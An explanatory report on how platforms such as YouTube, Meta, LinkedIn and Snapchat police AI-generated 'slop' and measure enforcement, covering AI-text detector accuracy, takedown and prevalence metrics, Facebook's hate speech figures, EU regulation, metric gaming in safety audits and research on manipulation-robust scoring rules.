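### The channels that disappeared in January 2026

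In November 2025 Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, published a list of the most popular AI slop channels. By late January 2026, 16 of the top 100 had disappeared or had no videos left, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*. Together, those 16 had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

According to YouTube's own account, obtained by Roth (2026) in *YouTube's top AI slop channels are disappearing*, the company had removed 11 of the channels on Kapwing's list under its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams, and had suspended one from the Partner Program. Many reports credited YouTube with all 16 removals, but the owners of the remaining channels had renamed them, made them private or deleted them. Some of those owners may have been trying to avoid a penalty, since a new name makes a channel harder to find from a published list.

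One of the vanished channels, Imperio de Jesus, had over 5.8 million subscribers and offered quizzes meant to strengthen viewers' faith. Whether such videos are worthless is partly a matter of taste. The harm was clearer with Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that used AI to make fake film trailers and were terminated by YouTube in December 2025. They had over a billion views, and according to OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025), the trailers misled millions of people. A reviewer can establish that deception just by checking whether the studio released the trailer.

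### Viewers' ratings and creators who stay off camera

On 17 March 2026 YouTube began showing some viewers a survey that asks, on a five-point scale, whether a video feels like AI slop, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026). The question combines judgements about a video's origin and its quality, but a viewer can enjoy a video they recognise as AI-made, or dislike one and wrongly blame AI.

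YouTube has not said how it will use the survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. Critics suspect that Google could use them to train Veo, its video generator, to avoid whatever viewers recognise as slop. Future AI videos would then lose those signs whether or not their content improved, and the survey would have helped make the signs useless as a proxy for poor content.

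If the ratings affect ranking, creators who never show their faces have particular reason to worry. TechNews' *YouTube 加強審核 AI 垃圾內容，不露臉創作者慘遭池魚之殃* (2026), which covers the crackdown's unintended harm, points out that such channels existed for years before the AI boom and that many owners stay off camera for privacy or style. Constantin (2026) writes in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera.

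YouTube's published payment rules cannot settle that claim, because it is about ranking. Even if faceless channels have lost views, the loss could have several causes. YouTube might be demoting videos for lacking a face, or for other features they often share, such as stock footage and a flat voice. Viewers might also have become suspicious and started skipping them. Since YouTube's recommendations respond to what people watch, the videos would then lose reach without any new penalty.

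To help test whether YouTube's ranking system penalises faceless videos, creators could choose at random which of their next videos to appear in. If viewers clicked on both kinds equally often and watched them for equally long, but YouTube recommended the faceless ones less, the ranking system would be a more likely cause than viewers' preferences.

A penalty for staying off camera would be a good example of the inversion in the strategic classification models. Somebody who hides their face for privacy can escape the penalty only by giving it up, while a slop operator can generate a presenter. Some already do so. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found synthetic news anchors across a coordinated network of channels about the war in Ukraine.

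### Demoting copies and repairing channels

On 1 October 2026 YouTube announced a demotion based on copying rather than AI use. Channels that mainly re-upload other creators' Shorts, YouTube's short videos, without significant changes "will likely see less distribution". *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* (Rijo, 2026) notes that YouTube did not define "significant", set a threshold or give channels a way to check whether they are affected. On Instagram, by contrast, an account becomes eligible for recommendation again once most of its posts from the past 30 days are original, and the owner can look up its status.

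Copying is closer to a harm than using a synthetic voice is, because the original creator may lose viewers to the copy. But YouTube has to identify the original correctly, which it apparently failed to do for SplashPlate.

Later in October YouTube began testing an alternative to immediate termination for spam. YouTube locks an eligible channel for 30 days, during which the owner cannot upload videos or post comments (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*). The owner can appeal, or edit or delete the offending videos and submit the channel for review. If the channel fails the review, the owner can still save it within the 30 days by deleting every video.

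An honest creator may keep their subscribers by deleting videos, but they can lose weeks of work with each one, while a slop operator can generate replacements as soon as the channel reopens. The appeal therefore matters more to a wrongly accused creator than the chance to delete.

### What other platforms measure

Other platforms introduced rules on AI-made content in the summer of 2026. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, compares several of them:

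| Platform | What the rule depends on | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (payments) | Mainly repetition and templates across a channel | Loss of income |
| LinkedIn | A reader's impression that a post "seems like AI slop" | A report to LinkedIn |
| Snapchat | AI having generated the whole video | No recommendation on Spotlight, its short-video feed |
| TikTok | AI-generated images or sound showing realistic people or scenes | A visible label |
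| Meta (advertisements) | Use of generative AI to make or edit the advertisement | A visible label |

LinkedIn added its report button on 30 July. It also replaced its AI tool for rewriting posts with one that corrects grammar without changing the writer's voice. Like YouTube's survey, the button records users' impressions. If reports reduce a post's reach, people who naturally write in a formal, even style could lose readers, and so could anyone whom enough users dislike. X uses a language model instead of readers' impressions to decide which replies to label as AI-written.

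Snapchat's rule, which followed two days later, is based on how a video was made. People can still use Snapchat's own AI tools to edit or enhance a video without losing recommendations. A slop operator might escape the rule by adding a few seconds of real footage, since the video would no longer be fully AI-generated. An artist who deliberately generates every frame would have to change the work to escape it.

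TikTok and Meta use labels to inform viewers about a video's origin, and viewers decide for themselves what it is worth. Wrong or misleading labels can still harm people. In 2024 Meta began labelling images "Made with AI", based partly on data that editing software had stored in the file. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, and that July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The software had correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but viewers could reasonably take the original label to mean that the scene had never existed.

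Meta now attaches AI labels to advertisements automatically, and advertisers cannot opt out. It may reject an advertisement that does not disclose its use of AI, and it can suspend accounts for repeated breaches. A labelling rule can therefore also carry a penalty, though here it is for concealing the use of AI.

### Whether platforms can detect AI use

AI-text detectors deserved their poor reputation. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-written. They made far fewer mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the non-native essays, the share classed as AI-written fell to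 about 12%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged.

Newer detectors can do much better. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on human and AI-written passages of various lengths and kinds. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged 0.5% or less of the human passages while missing little AI text, and it stayed accurate on AI text that other tools had rewritten to sound human. The open-source detector did far worse, so accuracy depends heavily on which detector a platform chooses.

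Even at an error rate of 0.5%, a platform that checked one human-written script from each of 3 million channels would wrongly flag 15,000 of them. Error rates for text are also a poor guide to those for video, where a detector has to judge images and sound. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) describes videos from Google's Veo as "almost indistinguishable" from those that creators make themselves.

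### Whether AI use indicates harm

Even a perfect detector would show only how somebody made a video, not whether it is worth watching. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100,000 videos, of which 20,000 are AI-made. Of the AI-made videos, 8,000 are worthless, as are 8,000 of the 80,000 made without AI. If the platform demotes every AI-made video with no detection errors, it demotes 12,000 decent videos along with 8,000 worthless ones, a precision of 40%, and misses the 8,000 worthless videos made without AI.

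| Videos | Worthless | Decent |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-made, all demoted | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Made without AI, none demoted | 8,000 | 72,000 |

The rule could work well with different numbers. If 18,000 of the AI-made videos were worthless, its precision would be 90%. Its precision depends on how people use AI, which changes as the tools spread. YouTube counted more than a million channels using AI tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026). Many of those creators may have only translated a video or tidied up the editing, so AI use alone is probably a weak sign of harm.

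YouTube takes a similar position. Its spokesman Boot Bullwinkle told Roth that people can use generative AI "to make both high and low quality content". Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reports that Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, promised in a January 2026 letter to fight slop and support good AI content. YouTube also has a commercial interest in distinguishing the two, because it offers AI tools to its creators.

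AI use is a better sign of harm when it comes with a false claim. A synthetic voice reading a poem need not mislead anybody, but one presented as a doctor's does. YouTube's rule on AI experts therefore targets harm more accurately than a general penalty on synthetic presenters would, although it still applies to an invented doctor whose advice is sound.

### How much AI slop remains

The most widely cited measurement predates the removals of January 2026. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and examined the first 500 Shorts it was shown. It classed 21% as AI-generated and 33% as "brainrot", its term for compulsive, low-quality videos, whether or not AI-made. Kapwing says that 21% to 33% of the feed may be slop or brainrot, which suggests that the categories overlap, although some news reports add the two figures together. The sample came from a single account with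 no viewing history, so it does not show what established users see.

Kapwing also looked at 15,000 trending channels and found 278 that published nothing but AI slop. By October 2025 these channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube’s AI slop problem and how marketers can compete*. The 16 channels that disappeared had about 7% as many views and 16% as many subscribers. In late January 2026 Tubefilter still found several slop channels in its weekly list of the world's 50 most-watched channels.

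Investigators have since found large groups of channels whose videos were deceptive as well as AI-made. The war network that DFRLab exposed in March 2026 had nearly 2 billion views, and one of its videos claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* identified 24 channels that mainly posted AI-generated courtroom, legal or police videos and had over 1.7 billion views. Two channels in this niche impersonated the former special counsel Jack Smith. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, August 2026) reported on channels that drew large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run US states.

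These totals do not show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, because a channel may have collected most of its views before YouTube tightened its enforcement. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Kapwing's test regularly, with many new accounts in several countries and the same definition of slop each time. They would also need to count deceptive videos separately from dull ones, since YouTube could reduce one kind and not the other.

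Some of YouTube's enforcement has followed outside reports. In September 2026 it acted against "ghost creators" days after the news site Semafor named their accounts (Tani and Massara, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*). Emarat Al Youm's *«يوتيوب» تشن حملة ضد «صنّاع المحتوى الوهميين» وتغلق 20 قناة* (2026) reports that YouTube closed 20 channels and describes a business that made cheap, provocative political videos for advertising revenue.

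## Takedown counts and safety scores: how enforcement is measured

YouTube closed 20 "ghost creator" channels in 2026. Counting the closures is much easier than measuring how many viewers they protected from deception. This difference helps explain why platforms keep weak proxies. Regulators, advertisers and journalists judge enforcement by numbers, and a rule that acts on a visible sign produces plenty of removals to report. If a platform dropped such a rule to spare honest users, it would report fewer removals and might seem to have stopped trying.

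### Four common measures

Platforms mostly describe their enforcement with four numbers:

- The takedown count is the number of items the platform acted on in a given period.
- The proactive rate is the share of those items that the platform found before a user reported them.
- Prevalence is the share of all views that went to content that breaks the rules.
- The error rate is the share of removals that were mistakes, or 100% minus precision.

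Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives takedown counts, proactive rates and prevalence for hateful conduct, as well as how much content users appealed and how much Meta restored. The amount restored is a poor substitute for the error rate, because many people never appeal and Meta also restores some posts when circumstances change.

Takedown counts and proactive rates can rise while users see as much harm as before. Suppose a platform serves 100 million views a month, of which 100,000 are views of hateful posts. It removes 500 hateful posts, 300 that its software found and 200 that users reported. The next month is the same, except that a spammer uploads 1,500 copies of a hateful image the software already recognises, and the software deletes them before anyone sees them. The takedown count quadruples and the proactive rate rises from 60% to 90%, but prevalence is still 0.1%.

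The proactive rate also rises if the platform neglects user reports. If it removes only 20 of the 200 reported posts, the other 180 stay up and the rate reaches 94%.

| Situation | Posts removed | Found before a report | Proactive rate | Prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First month | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Spammer adds 1,500 copies | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 0.1% |
| Platform neglects reports | 320 | 300 | 94% | 0.1% or more |

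Prevalence is a closer measure of harm, but estimating it means taking a random sample of views and deciding which ones showed material that broke the rules. This works badly for very rare material: if one view in a million shows it, a sample of 100,000 views will probably contain none. That may be one reason platforms still report weaker measures. According to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026), Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them proactively, but neither figure measures how much it missed.

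### Facebook's hate speech figures

In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech and found about 95% of them itself, according to Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020). Hate speech made up 10 to 11 of every 10,000 content views. A year later, the share Facebook found itself was over 97%, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), a company post by its vice-president for integrity.

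Facebook's own researchers had meanwhile estimated that the company removed very little of the hate speech on its platform. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed their notes to the US securities regulator and the press in 2021. According to the NZ Herald, a group of researchers estimated in March 2021 that Facebook acted on 3% to 5% of hate speech and 0.6% of violent content. A senior engineer had estimated 2% for hate speech in 2019 and expected that getting beyond 10% to 20% would be very hard without a major change of strategy.

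News reports differ on what these percentages measure. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, quotes an internal document stating that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech "posted to Facebook". Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the March figure as a share of hate speech views. The two shares could differ widely if Facebook mainly removed either posts that few people had seen or popular ones.

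A platform can have a proactive rate of 95% while removing only 5% of hateful posts, because the rate is calculated only from posts that were removed. Kissane gives the example of 2,000 hateful posts, of which Facebook removes 100. If its software found 95 of these and users reported the other 5, the proactive rate is 95%, but the software has found only 4.75% of the hateful posts, and 1,900 are still up.

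The share of removed content that software flagged is easy to confuse with the share of all violating content that Facebook catches. Kissane found several news outlets reporting that Facebook caught about 95% of all hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a similar slip about terrorist content in April 2018. He told senators that software had flagged 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content "that we take down", but told the House of Representatives the next day that it could find and take down 99% of such content "in our system". Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which assesses technology companies' policies, called Facebook's public and internal figures "not technically contradictory" but saw them as part of a long-standing strategy of obfuscation.

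Rosen denied that Facebook had misrepresented its progress. He acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should judge the company by prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05%. He also pointed out that Facebook demotes suspected hate speech when it is not sure enough to remove it. A lower threshold for automatic removal would remove more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech.

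One of the leaked notes described Facebook's method as training a classifier to delete posts automatically at 95% precision, and concluded that this was "never going to make much of a dent". Facebook had set the threshold high enough to spare most honest users, which is a reasonable defence of removing little, but it meant that the classifier missed many posts that broke the rules.

Hate speech is a small share of what people view with or without removals, so low prevalence does not show that removals were effective. If removals prevented 5% of the hate speech views that would otherwise have occurred, prevalence without them would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%. In that case, most of the fall that Rosen reported must have come from something else, such as demotion or people posting less hate speech.

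The internal documents also describe a real example of the neglected complaints in the table. Around 2019, according to Fox Business, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its software look more successful in the published statistics. The documents do not establish that Facebook intended this effect, and it could have made the changes just to save money.

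### Meta's change of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate excluded Meta's action against large-scale spam attacks. At 2 million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

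Meta continued to search for illegal content and serious violations, but began to rely more on user reports for less severe ones. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the amount of hateful conduct removed from Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, action on bullying or harassment fell from 7.9 million pieces to 5.1 million. Action against fake accounts, however, rose from 631 million to 1 billion.

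By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had reduced mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Mistakes can fall largely because a platform removes less. In a hypothetical example, a platform cuts its removals from 1,000,000 posts to 400,000 and its error rate from 15% to 9%. Mistakes fall by 76%, from 150,000 to 36,000, and correct removals fall from 850,000 to 364,000. If the error rate had stayed at 15%, mistakes would still have fallen by 60%.

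Precision is therefore more informative, and Meta began publishing it in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If Meta measured both in the same way, the share of removals that were mistakes had fallen from between 10% and 20% to about 8% or 9%, although a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

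Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower than one removal in ten because it describes the same mistakes as a share of hundreds of billions of items, not just of the items removed. For every 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million mistaken removals.

Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of harm. Early exceptions were violent content and bullying, which both increased on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The table gives later changes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers late 2025, and from the report on the first half of 2026.

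| Content | Change in prevalence | Period | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or graphic, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Late 2025 | Adjusted detection technology |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Late 2025 | Reviewer training and workflows |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
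| Violent or graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Real-world events |
| Violent or graphic, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | Real-world events |

Meta credits its own technology for both falls and attributes all three rises to measurement or outside events. These explanations may all be right, but outsiders cannot check them. In the last two rises, exposure to violent content grew by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram, although the changes were small in percentage points.

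The figures suggest but cannot establish that Meta could stop removing millions of posts without most kinds of harm becoming much more visible. This is because Meta changed its rules, enforcement and labelling within a year, and published no comparison with users unaffected by the changes.

### What a company's own figures leave out

Prevalence covers only posts that break a platform's rules. Meta relaxed its rules on hate speech in January 2025, so some posts that used to count as violations no longer do. That change would lower measured prevalence even if people saw the same posts.

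It could also help explain a dispute in June 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star, 2026, *Watchdog*). Both could be right if the group counted comments that Meta now allows, or if the comments it studied attract a very small share of all views. To settle the matter, both sides would have to apply one definition to the same random sample of views.

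Precision also depends on the rules, because Meta counts a removal as correct if the post broke its policies. Under the old "shaheed" ban, removing the resident's complaint about a road would not have counted as an error. When a platform writes a proxy into its rules, its published error rate doesn't include the honest users it penalises for matching that proxy.

An average can also hide a group that sees far more harm than others. If teenagers account for 10% of views and 0.5% of what they see is harmful, compared with 0.1% for adults, overall prevalence is 0.14%, close to the adult figure. In August 2026 a federal jury in California heard that Instagram had shown teenagers content about eating disorders, suicide, bullying and violence at a much higher rate than adults, according to MLex (2026). Meta had not previously reported those statistics, and the jury heard that company lawyers had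 removed them from internal documents. The jury never ruled on them because Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion the next day, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports.

Prevalence figures also depend on how reviewers label the sample. Meta attributed several increases in prevalence in 2025 to better training for these reviewers, so the earlier figures were probably too low. In March 2026 it announced that AI would help measure prevalence in later reports. If that AI misses the same harmful content as the AI that removes posts, the content will stay online without raising the published figure.

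An independent audit can catch some of these problems. Facebook committed in 2021 to having the accounting firm EY audit its metrics. Auditors can check whether a company followed its stated method, but passing that check doesn't mean the company's rules describe harm well.

### Deadlines and the European database

Governments add to the pressure for countable results. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in 2018, required large social networks to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful content generally within seven days. Networks could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures, but the Act set no fine for removing a lawful post. A moderator who was unsure near the deadline therefore had a reason to delete. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely replaced NetzDG in 2024.

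In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, Keller (2024) writes that trust and safety staff expect regulators to focus on how quickly platforms resolve complaints, because speed is easy to measure and sounds neutral. Keller, a former Google lawyer, warns that time targets distort moderators' choices. Moderators may favour a rule they can enforce with one click over one that takes several, even when the slower one describes the post better.

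The DSA also requires platforms to report each moderation decision to a public database. By October 2024, the database contained over nine billion reports on decisions made since August 2023. Each report has more than a dozen required data points, and platforms choose the grounds for a decision from the regulator's categories. These include gender-based violence but have no equivalent for violence based on sexual orientation.

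The database records the category of each decision but not the post. Anyone can look up how often Discord, a chat service, removed content as a "risk for public security", but cannot read what the users wrote. Researchers can compare how many posts platforms remove and the reasons they give. They cannot calculate precision, the share of removals that were correct, because they would need to see the posts to judge them. They also cannot find harmful posts that a platform left up.

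Keller accepts that large platforms need consistent, visible procedures, since otherwise they "can only ever check their own homework". But she worries about what the paperwork displaces. A moderator at a smaller platform told her that the team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe".

### How a platform could game a safety score

Regulators are also becoming interested in what platforms recommend. Ofcom, the British regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommendation systems, and has warned that users might game those systems. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines how the platform itself could game those safety metrics, which would give the regulator the same problem that platforms have with manipulative users.

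In their model, a classifier gives every item v a score m(v) between 0 and 1, with higher scores for content that looks more harmful. If x(v) is the share of recommendations that go to v, the platform's overall score is

M = Σ x(v) × m(v)

The platform passes the audit if M is no higher than a published budget. But many items have equally harmful variants that score differently. A platform can show a video with another thumbnail or caption, or choose among several paraphrases of a post. Burnat and Davidson take an example from the HateCheck test sentences, where "I hate women" and "I detest women" express the same hatred. If a classifier gives the second a lower score, the platform can improve its audit result by recommending that one instead.

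Their main example has four harmless items and three classes of harmful ones. Each harmful class contains an original and an altered version that does the same harm.

| Harmful class | Score of original | Score of altered version | Score of both after repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| H2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| H3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

At a budget of 0.20, the platform can use the altered version of H1 for every recommendation. All of its recommendations would then be harmful, but it would still pass because that version scores 0.15.

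The repair is to give each item the highest score of any item in its class. Swapping one variant for another then changes nothing. It also lets the auditor calculate a limit on harm. Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful. After the repair every harmful item scores at least 0.85, so harmful items alone contribute at least 0.85 × H to the overall score. If the platform passes at 0.20, then

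0.85 × H ≤ 0.20, so H ≤ 0.235

At most 23.5% of its recommendations can be harmful. Without the repair, the lowest score of a harmful item is 0.10, and the same calculation gives H ≤ 2.0. This limit of 200% is meaningless because harmful items cannot exceed 100% of recommendations.

The limit of 23.5% applies whatever the platform is trying to achieve. Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would do if it maximised only its own benefit, such as viewing time. At a budget of 0.20, harmful items made up 100% of its recommendations before the repair and 7.4% afterwards. The platform's benefit fell from 0.820 to 0.672, which gives it a reason to resist the repair. Using the average score of each class instead of the highest would also stop the swapping, but would loosen the limit on harm to 42.1%.

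Burnat and Davidson invented the items, scores and benefits in all these tests, so the tests do not show that any real platform has gamed an audit in this way. The repair also requires a classifier that recognises at least one version of every harmful item. If the highest score in one harmful class were 0.05, the limit at a budget of 0.20 would be 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately as uncertified.

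Someone also has to decide which items belong together. If the auditor puts a post condemning an insult in the same class as the insult, the harmless post gets the harmful one's score. If the auditor wrongly labels a harmful item as harmless, the platform can recommend it any number of times. Even if human labellers agree on most items, they can't guarantee the limit, because a platform could fill its recommendations with the few items they got wrong.

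## Remedies and the evidence for them

Burnat and Davidson propose a remedy that removes a platform's gain from swapping one harmful item for another. A platform can also reduce its users' gain from gaming its metrics by giving less weight to signs that are easy to fake.

### Relying less on signs that are easy to fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why a rule can become more accurate by using less of the information available. In their model, a search engine wants each site's score y to match the site's true quality η. It observes only a signal x, such as the site's text and metadata, and sets

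y = βx + β₀

The weight β determines how strongly the score responds to the signal. Owners inflate their signals in proportion to that weight:

x = η + mβγ

Here γ is an owner's ability to game the signal and m is how easy the signal is to manipulate in general. As the weight increases, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about quality.

An invented case with four sites and m = 1 shows the effect. Two sites are poor (η = 0) and two are good (η = 2). In each pair, one owner does no gaming (γ = 0) and the other is skilled at it (γ = 2). The signal equals quality before anyone games it, so the search engine starts with a weight of 1. At that weight, the poor site with the skilled owner sends a signal of 2, the same as the good site whose owner does no gaming. The table gives each site's score at three weights, with β₀ chosen so that the average score is right.

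| Site | True quality | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.68 | Score at β = 0.59 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor, no gaming | 0 | −1.00 | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| Poor, skilled gaming | 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Good, no gaming | 2 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| Good, skilled gaming | 2 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 1.94 |
| Average squared error | | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

If the search engine keeps re-estimating its rule from new data until the rule stops changing, the weight settles at about 0.68. Lowering it further, to 0.59, brings all four scores closer to the truth. But the search engine then has to keep the weight fixed. Re-estimating it from the signals that owners send at 0.59 would give about 0.74, and adopting that weight would encourage more gaming.

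Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below any positive weight at which re-estimation would settle. However, it can exceed the naive starting weight of 1 if the owners of poor sites tend to be more skilled at gaming and the signal is hard to manipulate. Gaming then narrows the gap between the signals of poor and good sites, and the search engine needs a larger weight to widen it again.

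### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran an experiment to test rules that anticipate gaming, with participants who had money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones, similar to the apps some Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. They offered randomly chosen payments for single actions, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

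They then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income from phone use. The standard rule assumed that people would behave as before, while the robust rule accounted for how they would respond to the rule. For income, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted only 0.1 cents because people can easily change how many texts they send.

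In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Participants were randomly assigned a rule, and whether they could see it was also random. Björkegren and colleagues explain in their 2026 online appendix that people who saw the rule received the formula in ordinary language, along with sliders that showed the payment for different numbers of calls and texts.

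| Rule | Typical error when secret | Typical error when disclosed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The error is the gap between what the rule paid and what it should have paid, with large gaps weighted more heavily. Disclosing the standard rule increased the error by 23%, while disclosing the robust rule instead increased it by 9.3%. These figures pool several characteristics. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was small enough to be due to chance.

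This is the best available evidence that a platform can measure how easy each sign is to fake and use the results to build a better rule. The method is less certain to work as well for penalties. The experiment offered rewards, and participants seemed to respond less when the researchers deducted money for a behaviour than when they paid for it. The participants were ordinary phone users, not professional manipulators, and the phone data was only a weak predictor of income and intelligence to begin with.

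The main cost of the method is paying people to game each sign. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how others would respond. Their guesses correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. In simulations, rules based on the guesses predicted income considerably better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well.

A platform could adapt the experiment by paying testers to evade its penalties. It would need to test honest users and hired manipulators separately, because a penalty backfires when manipulators can hide the penalised sign more easily than honest users can.

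### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

The Kenya experiment also supports the case for secrecy. When participants knew the rule, 75.4% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they did not.

Platforms often combine secrecy with retraining, updating a rule as people adapt to it. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how badly retraining can fail, the rule kept alternating between two very inaccurate versions, although each looked accurate on its training data. In another simulation, based on the Kenyan data, the retrained rule came close to the robust rule after about four rounds but then got worse.

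Secrecy also favours people with the means to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in one day. An honest borrower has no reason to do this. An operator with a hundred accounts has a similar advantage against X's spam filters.

A secret rule can be less accurate than a published one. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, by Ghalme and colleagues, defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error that results when users have to guess the rule. It also identifies conditions under which this price is positive, so the platform would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

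For example, suppose that honest users have signals of up to 7, manipulators have signals of 9 or more, and everyone is willing to lower their signal by up to 2.5 to escape a penalty. A manipulator at 9 can escape the penalty if the threshold is 7, but not if it is 6. If the platform publishes a threshold of 6, honest users between 6 and 7 lower their signals and avoid the penalty. If it keeps that threshold secret and those users guess that it is 7, they leave their signals unchanged and the platform penalises them.

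Kominers and Shapiro (2024), in *Robust Content Moderation*, study what a moderator can achieve regardless of how the audience reacts. They find that the moderator must remove information in a way that the audience cannot undo. A warning label leaves the original claim readable, so someone who distrusts the platform can ignore the label. Blocking a post may not help either if readers can get the same information elsewhere.

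In one of Kominers and Shapiro's examples, a platform that wants to suppress bomb-building instructions has to remove every version, including those in code. If the same information is useful for making fertiliser, removing it prevents that use too. They also show that readers who think a moderator adds no information have reason to look for the unmoderated version. Secret rules give users little basis for trust, which is an argument for publishing them, but Kominers and Shapiro's model does not show that publication would restore trust.

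A platform has the strongest case for publishing the signs it penalises when they are hard to hide without also stopping the harm, as with links to malware. Honest users can then learn what to avoid, and manipulators gain little. A platform has better reason to withhold details when signs are easy to change, such as wording. X, for example, withholds the prompts for its spam detector. A platform should expect the protection from secrecy to wear off. Honest users also still need to know which of their posts the platform penalised and why.

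### Matching the penalty to the evidence

A platform can limit the damage from an unreliable sign by responding mildly to it. Let p be the probability that an account is harmful, given the evidence. Let B be the harm that a penalty prevents if the account is harmful, and C the cost it imposes if the account is honest. The penalty is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(B + C)

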